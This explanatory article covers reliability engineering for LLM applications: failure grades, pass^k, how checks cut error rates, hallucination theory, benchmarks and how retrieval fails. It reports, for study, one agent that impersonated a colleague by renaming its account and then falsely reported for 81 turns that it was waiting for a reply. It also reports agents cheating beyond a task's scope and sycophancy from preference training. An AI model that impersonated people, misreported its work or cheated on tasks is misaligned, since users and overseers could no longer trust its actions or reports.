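# Reliability engineering for LLM applications: what external checks add to alignment training and retrieval

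## Stating what counts as failure and how often it may happen

Reliability engineering for LLM applications is the practice of keeping errors in software built on large language models below a rate its users can tolerate, and showing that they stay there. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text a fragment at a time. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. This teaches it a great deal about the world but rewards plausible continuations whether or not they are true. An LLM application is the model together with the software, data and people that produce the final output. One example is a customer service assistant that can look up and change bookings. An application whose model acts through software tools over several steps is usually called an agent.

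To make an LLM application dependable, developers usually begin with alignment training and retrieval augmentation (RAG). Alignment training shapes the model's behaviour after its initial training. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training pushes the LLM towards answers that the second model scores highly. RAG searches a collection of documents when a request arrives and adds passages that seem relevant to the model's input, so that the model can base its answer on them. Both techniques make a good answer more likely, but neither tests the answer the model actually produces.

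An LLM application needs a definition of failure and a limit on how often it may happen because some answers are still wrong. A hallucination is a claim in the output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes two that became public. Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and the case went to a tribunal in British Columbia. A report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government contained references to works that do not exist and a fabricated court quotation, apparently written by AI.

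An external check is any test of an output made outside the model call that produced it. There are three kinds:

- An exact validator applies a fixed rule or computation, such as a format rule, a database lookup, a test suite or a proof checker. Looking up each reference in a library catalogue could have exposed Deloitte's missing works.
- A model judge is a language model that accepts, rejects or scores another model's output. One could have compared the chatbot's answer with the airline's written fare policy, though the judge can itself be wrong.
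- A person can read the output before it goes out. People handle cases that nobody foresaw, and they are slow, expensive and fallible too.

### The three parts of a reliability claim

No one can check the claim "The assistant is 98% reliable" as it stands. Pan and colleagues require such a claim to come with a definition of failure, the operating conditions under which the figure holds, and documented evidence.

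Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to cover unacceptable processes as well as incorrect outcomes, including privacy breaches and unauthorised actions. They also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. That is sensible where the reasoning is used to authorise an action, but probably too strict for an assistant that only produces short answers someone can verify. If a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and declines or hands the case to a person, they count that as a success. This rule is right for most demanding uses, but it means that an application that declines everything never fails. An error rate should therefore be reported with the answer rate, the share of requests that the system answers itself.

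*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable template for specifying an agent's task by the outcome it must reach, the conditions that must stay true throughout, the actions the agent may take and the resources it may spend. One of the paper's cases shows why specifying only the outcome is not enough. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. If failure were defined only as not obtaining the repository, this case would be recorded as an unfinished task, with no mention of the renamed account, which nobody restored.

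Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and model version to which a reliability figure applies. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no component has broken down. A reliability figure measured while the document collection was up to date does not cover this case. Evidence, the third part, combines tests before release with monitoring afterwards, and it is no longer valid once the model or anything else in the configuration changes.

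Benchmarks are the easiest evidence to get. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring them. Its main result is usually average accuracy, which provides none of the three parts.

A benchmark score does not define failure, since it counts a harmless error and a ruinous one equally, and sometimes the marking is wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) re-examined parts of fifteen older benchmarks that the field had retired as solved. On most of them, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the apparent model failures. After the faults were removed, every model tested still made real errors on most of the tasks. Those models date from January 2025 and much better ones have followed, but the measurement problem is the same. If a few per cent of a test's questions are faulty, a score of 95%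 cannot distinguish a model that errs once in a thousand from one that errs once in thirty.

An average success rate also hides differences between operating conditions. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks in five domains, such as changing an order or updating an insurance claim, and used software to check the databases afterwards for wrong, missing or extra changes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of attempts overall, but 80.7% in retail and 49.9% in hotel and travel booking. A developer who relied on the average to plan a booking assistant would expect about a third of attempts to fail, although about half failed in that domain.

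A benchmark score measures a model under the benchmark's own instructions and tools, but the builder needs results for the exact configuration that will go into service. Improved accuracy also does not automatically improve reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) found only small reliability gains across 15 models whose capabilities had clearly grown.

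### Grading failures and setting a rate for each grade

The aviation industry has specified what counts as failure and how often it may happen for decades. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration guidance circular for makers of large aircraft, sorts failure conditions by the severity of their effects and allows more severe ones a lower probability.

| Grade | Typical effect | Allowable average probability per flight hour |
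|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion or less |

The FAA attaches two conditions to these figures that are easy to overlook when copying the numbers. The figures only supplement engineering judgment, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, even if its estimated probability is low.

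Industrial plants use another scale, the four safety integrity levels (SIL) in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. According to Rausand's university lecture slides, *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a SIL 1 function that operates only on rare demand may fail on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands, and a SIL 4 function on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Functions in frequent or continuous use have hourly limits instead, from 10⁻⁶–10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 1 down to 10⁻⁹–10⁻⁸ at SIL 4.

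These levels grade the protective device, such as an emergency shutdown, and the nearest counterpart in an LLM application is the external check. A check that misses one wrong answer in five would not reach even the lowest level. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because "rare demand" in the standard means at most once a year, while a busy assistant produces wrong answers for the check to catch every day. The type of failure also differs. Rausand separates random hardware failures from systematic ones, which follow deterministically from a cause and go away only when somebody changes the design. Many failures in LLM applications look closer to the systematic kind.

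For a particular application it is easier to start from the number of incidents its owner could live with and divide by the traffic. Take an airline's assistant that receives 2,000 requests a day. The grades and numbers here are invented, but the procedure is general:

- An incomplete answer that the customer can put right by asking again. The airline tolerates 20 a day, or 1 request in 100.
- A wrong statement about a fare or refund on which the customer then spends money. The airline tolerates one a week, or 1 in 14,000.
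- Cancelling the wrong ticket, or showing one customer's booking to another. The airline tolerates one in ten years, or about 1 in 7 million.

Nobody will demonstrate the last of these rates by reading transcripts. The builder would do better to borrow the no-single-failure rule and design the software so that one model error cannot cause the outcome. For instance, the booking system could refuse access to any record outside the logged-in customer's account.

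Keeping the grades separate matters more than the exact numbers. Pan and colleagues define risk in the usual way, as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, but warn that severity in agent systems is heavy-tailed, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. A single average therefore mostly reflects the harmless failures until a catastrophic one occurs.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

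LLMs usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Two measures account for this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because customers with the same problem each get one attempt and expect the same result.

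To estimate either, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the estimates for one task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the tester averages them over all tasks. A task that succeeds in 15 of 20 runs has a plain success rate of 75%, a pass@2 of 95% and a pass^2 of 55%.

Pass@k is the relevant measure when there is a way to identify the successful attempt, such as a test suite for some kinds of code. Otherwise, it overstates reliability. On the business tasks of Li and colleagues, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 runs on 89% of tasks, but in all 20 runs on only 11%. Coding agents in *SWE Atlas* (2026) showed a smaller gap over fewer runs, with scores falling by a factor of two to three when they had to succeed in all three runs rather than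 at least one.

The way pass^k falls also shows that failures cluster by task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts on the business tasks. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have succeeded in all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks. It actually did so on 47.5%, and on the rest it succeeded in only about 36% of attempts. This clustering helps a builder who can identify the dependable tasks and restrict the application to them. Twenty successes are still modest evidence of reliability, since the model would pass all 20 runs more often than not on a task with a true success rate of 97%.

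### How errors add up over many steps

An agent that must get every step right is less likely to complete the whole task than any single step. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and nothing corrects mistakes, then all t steps succeed with probability p^t. For twenty steps at 99% each, that is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). With 99% steps, the success rate falls to 50% at 69 steps.

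The formula also gives the success rate each step needs to meet a target for the whole task. For a 20-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.95% of the time, which allows one wrong step in 2,000. Improving the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a benchmark of short questions, but it allows tasks to be ten times as long while meeting the same target.

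Both assumptions are questionable. Sinha and colleagues tested the constant error rate with a simple task. They gave the model a list matching words to numbers, then on each turn gave it a word whose number it had to add to a running total. Nearly all the models almost always got the first step right, but the best of the first group tested fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without written reasoning. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, and the more they planted, the more new errors the models made. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, so the constant-rate formula may be less misleading for them, at least on a task this simple.

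The steps of a real agent are dependent in a different way, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. These results suggest that a check between steps would have had evidence to find, although an LLM did the annotation and a sample of only failures cannot show how often agents recover. If a check catches four in five wrong steps and somebody then corrects them, the error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.2%, and a run of 20 steps succeeds 96% of the time.

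### What one check does to the error rate

A check's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it lets through, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it stops. The residual error rate is the share of delivered outputs that are wrong, which is the error rate users experience. For several checks, the joint miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that every check lets through. With a single check, it equals the false acceptance rate.

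Suppose an application produces 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong. A check passes 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so its false rejection rate is 5% and its false acceptance rate is 20%.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Delivered | 8,550 | 200 | 8,750 |
| Withheld | 450 | 800 | 1,250 |

The residual error rate is 200 out of 8,750, or 2.3%, down from 10%. The price is an answer rate of 87.5%, and more than a third of the withheld answers were right. In general, with e for the error rate before the check, a for the false acceptance rate and r for the false rejection rate:

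residual error rate = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·(1 − r))

answer rate = e·a + (1 − e)·(1 − r)

The same result is easier to work with as odds. A check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of its acceptance rate for right answers to its acceptance rate for wrong ones (Han, 2026, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*). Here the odds start at 9 to 1 and the ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, so the odds end at 42.75 to 1.

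The residual error rate therefore depends on both the check and the application. With the same check, 17% of delivered answers are wrong if the model is wrong half the time, and 0.2% if it is wrong 1% of the time. Improving the check lowers the residual rate almost entirely by reducing false acceptance. If the check in the example never rejected a right answer, the residual rate would fall only from 2.3% to 2.2%. The check would have to let through fewer than 1 wrong answer in 100, instead of the current 20, to reach 0.1% while still passing 95% of right answers.

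A check does harm unless it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a small model that barely meets this requirement. In one test, it accepted 78.6% of wrong items and rejected about 12% of right ones. In the example, this model would withhold 1,312 answers and lower the error rate from 10% to 9%.

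When the check rejects an answer, many applications ask the model again until the check accepts one. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), the share of correct answers then converges to the check's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, provided that the model has some chance of producing a correct answer. In the example, that would mean answering all 10,000 requests with 2.3% wrong. But if the 1,000 wrong answers came from 1,000 requests that the model always gets wrong, each retry would give a wrong answer another one-in-five chance of being accepted. Eventually all of them would be accepted, and the error rate would return to 10%. Since failures on the business tasks clustered heavily, a real application's error rate will probably fall between the two figures, and limiting retries is an easy precaution.

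A false acceptance rate should also be stated with its operating conditions. Han argues that the tester must measure it on the model's own errors, since a check can catch errors from elsewhere very well and still miss the ones this model tends to make. The tester should also measure the rate separately for each severity grade. If 900 of the 1,000 wrong answers are minor and 100 are major, and the check passes 135 of the minor ones and 65 of the major ones, its overall false acceptance rate is still 20% and the residual error rate is still 2.3%. But the false acceptance rate for major errors, the ones that cost customers money, is 65%, and the airline whose limit was one such answer in 14,000 requests would send out one in about 150.

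## Measuring the errors that remain after alignment training

The benefit of a check depends on the error rate of the answers it receives. Alignment training lowers that rate for many kinds of questions, but it is not designed to reach a particular rate, so builders have to measure the error rate that remains.

### What RLHF optimises

RLHF turns people's choices between pairs of answers into a training target in two steps:

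1. A reward model, trained on those choices, gives each answer a score r. Training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).
2. Further training changes the LLM so that its answers score highly on average, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. A number β sets the size of the penalty.

Two common variants serve the same purpose. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the LLM to the comparisons without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses a model instead of human raters.

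Only differences between scores matter in step 1. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave the predicted preferences unchanged, so no particular score indicates that an answer is right, or that it has a 99% chance of being right. Raters usually pick one of the two answers even when both are wrong. When a rater can't tell which answer is true, the choice depends on something else, such as how confident the answer sounds.

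A mild bias in those choices can become nearly fixed behaviour in the model. At the optimum of step 2, the model's probability for each answer is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. Suppose that raters prefer a confident guess to "I don't know" in 60% of comparisons, and that β is 0.1. The odds of guessing rather than abstaining then rise by a factor of (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. A model that started at even odds would end up guessing 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the optimum.

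Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. Imamura also cites work by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which found that preference data can favour agreeable or well-written answers over true ones. The airline's assistant might therefore wrongly agree with a customer who writes, "My fare is refundable, isn't it?" A test set of neutral questions would miss this error, so the tester should ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken belief built in, and compare the error rates.

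RLHF can also damage calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% probability are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Multiplying probabilities by e^(r/β) would have this effect, since it exaggerates the preferred answer's advantage. A builder therefore cannot assume that an aligned model's probabilities give its error rate.

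For mathematics and code, developers can reward correct results instead of preferred ones, which is closer to what a demanding application needs. However, Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on work with Kalai, argues that training destroys calibration when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Vempala and their co-authors, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explain hallucination in two parts. Pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, produces errors even if the text contains none. Later training fails to remove these errors because the usual scoring rewards guessing.

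The first part compares writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given answer is valid. Half the test items for this task are valid answers from the training text and half are random wrong ones. Any language model can do the task: it classes an answer as valid if it gives the answer a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers. With |V| for the number of valid answers, Kalai and colleagues prove that

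error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers above the cut-off and the share of such answers in the training text.

Birthdays that the training text never mentions illustrate the bound. If we leave out "I don't know" for now, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. With no information about the birthdays, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, and so classes them all as wrong. It misjudges every right date and no wrong ones, an error rate of one half. Here δ is zero, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a randomly chosen date is wrong.

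A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because δ is close to 1 if the training text nearly always gives a date. Pretraining discourages this behavior, since a model that puts too much or too little probability above the cut-off can lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. Later training does not have to preserve calibration, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

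For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated base model should hallucinate at least about as often as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms that matter more for smaller training sets. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate in this example is 18% for 100 million training examples, but under 8% for one million.

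The bound leaves many errors unexplained. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that models have often invented references, even though books and articles usually appear many times in training text. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. If so, that is another reason to look references up in a catalogue.

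The second part of the argument is that scoring only for accuracy rewards guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

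The *Nature* paper reports a test of a simple remedy on four models from late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. The paper gives accuracy and a net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones. The other figures in this table are calculated from those two and may be off by a point because of rounding.

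| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | No answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

Each model made far fewer errors but would have dropped on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. In another test, without the remedy, the instructions offered the models 0.75 points for declining a question, one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. This creates the same incentive as giving one point for a right answer, none for declining and taking off three for an error. All four models scored below zero on that second scale, so they would have done better to decline every question.

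The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage this kind of remedy. It does not show how much of today's hallucination comes from leaderboards, because nobody trained a model under the alternative scoring and compared the results. Developers can also train for something other than the leaderboard, and some now appear to do so.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Several papers prove that hallucination cannot be eliminated. These proofs do not set a minimum error rate for real applications, though they are sometimes quoted as if they did.

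Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any difference between a model's output and a function that gives the one correct output for each prompt. In their proof, they list all the models in some class and all possible prompts, then choose the correct outputs so that the first model is wrong on the first prompt, the second on the second, and so on. In a stronger version, every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts.

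The proof therefore concerns correct answers chosen to defeat the models, which the fares in an airline's table are not. Xu and colleagues also limit the result to models that learn only from examples of inputs and outputs, and say it does not apply when a model gets further information from a database or tools. They add that a model that never answers never hallucinates. A model that answers even one question outside its training data is wrong under some possible set of correct answers, but that set need not be the real one.

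A model can also be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still almost never be wrong in use. For example, infinitely many prompts are longer than a million characters, but the airline's assistant may never receive one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that the probability of hallucination can be brought as close to zero as desired, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs will be. This result is consistent with the impossibility proof and shows that low error rates are possible in principle, but not that any existing model has reached one.

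If a system can abstain, the problem becomes how many questions it can answer without error. Imamura considers systems that may answer yes, no or "I don't know", and counts only a wrong yes or no as a hallucination. No computer program of this kind can answer yes to every statement that a standard formal theory of arithmetic can prove and no to every statement it can refute, so a program that is never wrong must leave some of these statements unanswered. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only, or to questions whose answers are in a finite table of fares.

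A measured hallucination rate also depends on how hallucination is defined. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce, whether or not it is true. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even a correct new conclusion. A builder who needs true answers cannot use a rate defined this way.

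These results therefore set no minimum rate of wrong answers for an application that may abstain. But they give reason to expect that reducing errors will also reduce the number of questions it answers, at least where the model lacks the knowledge.

### Two leaders on one knowledge test

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this trade-off in current models. The test asks factual questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering, and reports three figures:

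- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The others in that group are partial answers and questions it did not attempt.
- The net score, from −100 to 100, rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

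Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both about 4%.

If the net score is right minus wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly. It fails to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. That figure is not directly comparable with the 4%, because the two percentages have different denominators. Claude Fable 5.2 has fewer questions left to get wrong, and it usually guesses when it does not know the answer.

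Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer to about 4% of the questions it does not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Argon's net score is at most 64 and its accuracy at most about 65%. The table assumes an accuracy of 50% for illustration.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon, if 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 50% |
| Wrong | 12% | 2% |
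| Partial or not attempted | 9% | 48% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Net score | 67 | 48 |
| Share of attempted answers that are wrong | 13% | 4% |

The last row excludes partial answers. Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses L points, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12L and the hypothetical Argon scores 50 − 2L. Argon scores higher when L exceeds 2.9. For an airline that has to compensate customers for wrong fare statements, L could easily be above 2.9.

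A low hallucination rate on its own can mislead. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. If such a model answered 5% of the questions correctly, it would answer 7.6% wrongly (8% of the other 95%), so most of its definite answers would be false. A builder comparing models needs the counts of right, wrong and declined answers, from which all the other measures can be calculated.

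These rates do not carry over directly to an application. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. An airline's customers will also ask different questions. The test measures recall, so it does not show how the same models perform with web search. However, the models show little sign of having memorised the published questions. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

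### Reliability and cheating in agents

Agents can fail in ways that a knowledge test does not detect. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability improved only slightly as the models became more capable. It used GAIA, which has 165 tasks involving web browsing, files and reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The researchers excluded the other 24 because they contained errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was.

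Their twelve metrics cover four dimensions:

- **Consistency** across repeated runs, measured by the outcome, the types of action, their order, and the resources used.
- **Robustness** to tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability**, meaning how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success. The metrics are calibration, discrimination (whether successes get higher confidence than failures) and the Brier score, which combines the two.
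- **Safety**, measured by how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

The overall score averages the first three. The researchers report safety separately because an average would hide rare but serious violations.

Over the 24 months, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, but outcome consistency stayed low. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to how a request was worded, which varies among real customers.

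Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. This may be the most important finding for builders. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a builder cannot use its confidence to identify the tasks that need a check.

The overall trend needs careful reading because the researchers designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy. For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs gets the maximum score of 1, and if it improves to three successes in five, its score falls to 0.04. The lack of progress may therefore come partly from models that have started to solve hard tasks some of the time. Such inconsistency is still a problem for anyone who needs the task done every time, but it is not evidence that training has stalled. The study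 also used only one software set-up per benchmark, and newer models have come out since.

Agents can also appear to succeed by cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines cheating as going outside the permitted scope of a task or taking an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. In its tests, the institute uses an LLM to search the record of each run for cheating. The LLM can miss cases, so the institute treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

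Undetected cheating can count as success and inflate the success rate that a builder relies on. A tester should therefore read a sample of the successful runs as well as the failed ones.

### How far better training could close the gap

There is a good case that training will solve much of the problem. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and its variants reduce hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Some errors disappear with a better model. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word and counts correctly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports significantly fewer hallucinations in GPT-5 than in earlier models. The recent figures are more impressive and include a hallucination rate of 4%, which means a model can learn to stop guessing on nearly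 all the questions it cannot answer.

Better training may soon be enough for applications that can tolerate one wrong answer in 100, and it probably already is for easy questions. It may not be enough for stricter targets. Gemini 4 Argon, with a hallucination rate of about 4% and an accuracy of at most about 65%, still answers more than 1 question in 100 wrongly on AA-Omniscience. The airline could accept a costly wrong statement about a fare in only 1 request in 14,000. The airline's questions are easier, so its assistant might do far better than the benchmark suggests, but nobody can work out how much better from the published scores.

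The builder has to measure the remaining errors on the application itself. The test questions should come from real requests and include some that the assistant cannot answer. Each question should also be tested in several wordings. *The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, gives the example of a model that may recall a fact for 99% of the plausible ways of asking and fail on the other 1%. An airline that tests only one wording of each question could record a perfect score and still give a wrong answer to one customer in 100.

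## Measuring the errors that remain after adding retrieval

Without retrieval, a model has to recall facts from its training. Retrieval removes many errors that come from missing knowledge, but it adds new ones when the software finds the wrong passage or the model misreads the right one. A builder should measure each stage separately, because a single error rate for the whole system does not show where the errors arise.

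### The stages of a retrieval system

Suppose a customer asks the airline's assistant, "Can I get my money back if I cancel tomorrow?" Six stages lie between the airline's documents and the reply:

1. Collection. The airline gathers its documents and splits them into passages. The current refund rule may be missing, or last year's rule may still sit beside it. To measure this, someone who knows the subject takes a sample of real questions and looks for the answers in the collection by hand.
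2. Search. The software turns the question into a query and fetches candidate passages. "Get my money back" may not match a rule about "reimbursement of unused coupons". The usual measure is recall, the share of test questions for which the candidates include the passage needed.
3. Ranking. The software sorts the candidates and gives the model only the top few. If it passes on five and the refund rule comes eighth, the model never sees the rule. Recall calculated again for the top five shows how much this stage loses.
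4. Reading. The model receives the rule but misunderstands it, or follows another passage that contradicts it. The tester can tell these apart by giving the model the right passage alone, then the same passage among the others.
5. Writing. The answer leaves out a condition, such as a deadline, or adds one that no passage contains. The tester splits the answer into single claims and compares each with the passages. Omissions need a separate list of the facts that a good answer must include.
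6. Citing. The answer names a document that does not exist, or a real one that does not say what the answer attributes to it. The tester should count these separately, because a lookup in a catalogue finds only the invented documents.

Failures in the first three stages do less damage if the model declines to answer when the right passage is missing. For example, if the passage reaches the model for 900 of 1,000 questions and the model misreads it 4% of the time, 36 of those answers are wrong. If the model declines the other 100 questions, 4% of delivered answers are wrong, compared with 13.6% if it answers all 100 wrongly.

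Models differ greatly in the kinds of errors they make. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of Korean financial conversations with supporting documents, includes a test in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the same 404 cases. GPT-4o gave 214 faulty responses, about three times Gemini's 68. However, 186 of GPT-4o's were needless refusals, leaving 28 wrong answers. Gemini gave more wrong answers than that, including 44 in cases where it should have declined. GPT-4o also answered far fewer questions, so the two models' error rates per delivered answer were probably similar. Both models are old, but newer ones also need separate counts of needless refusals and wrong answers.

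### Finding the stage that failed

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, automated this kind of diagnosis for models that search the web. For each wrong answer, their procedure runs two tests:

- The retrieval test looks for the pages known to contain the answer, or equivalent ones, among the search results. If they are missing, an LLM judges the queries. Good queries mean that the search failed, and poor ones mean that the model asked for the wrong thing.
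- The reading test gives the model only the right pages. If it still fails, it has misinterpreted them. If it succeeds, the procedure puts the other retrieved pages back, and a wrong answer now means that those pages distracted the model.

The second test runs even when retrieval has failed, so one wrong answer can have two recorded causes. The results agreed closely with human verification (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

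Hu and colleagues applied the procedure to questions whose answers change quickly. GPT-5.4 had the best accuracy, 48.6% from memory and 70.1% with search. Search raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 34.0% to 64.6%. Judging from the percentages, the set had only 144 questions, so each figure is uncertain by seven or eight points either way. The questions are also unusually hard, since nearly half come from a collection whose makers revised each question until leading models consistently failed. On the easiest of the three collections, GPT-5.4 with search got 86% right.

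The causes of these errors are more useful to a builder than the totals. The two leading models made most of their errors after retrieval, often following a conflicting page even when they had all the information they needed. For example, pages differ on the record for Album of the Year awards. An outdated page from before February 2024 lists two people tied on four wins, while a page from 2026 lists Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins, which answers a narrower question.

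Telling the model to trust the newest page would not solve this. The newest page may cover something slightly different, or an unreliable site may have republished an old claim under a new date. Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the misleading documents in two existing benchmarks were older than the right one, so a model could do well on those benchmarks just by choosing the newest document.

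An airline, unlike someone searching the web, controls the collection being searched, so it can delete superseded fare rules and label the rest by market and ticket type. If its failures resemble the ones in this study, that will probably reduce its error rate more than a better search engine would. The search tool still matters, because GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with third-party search tools than with its built-in search, so the stated operating conditions should include the tool.

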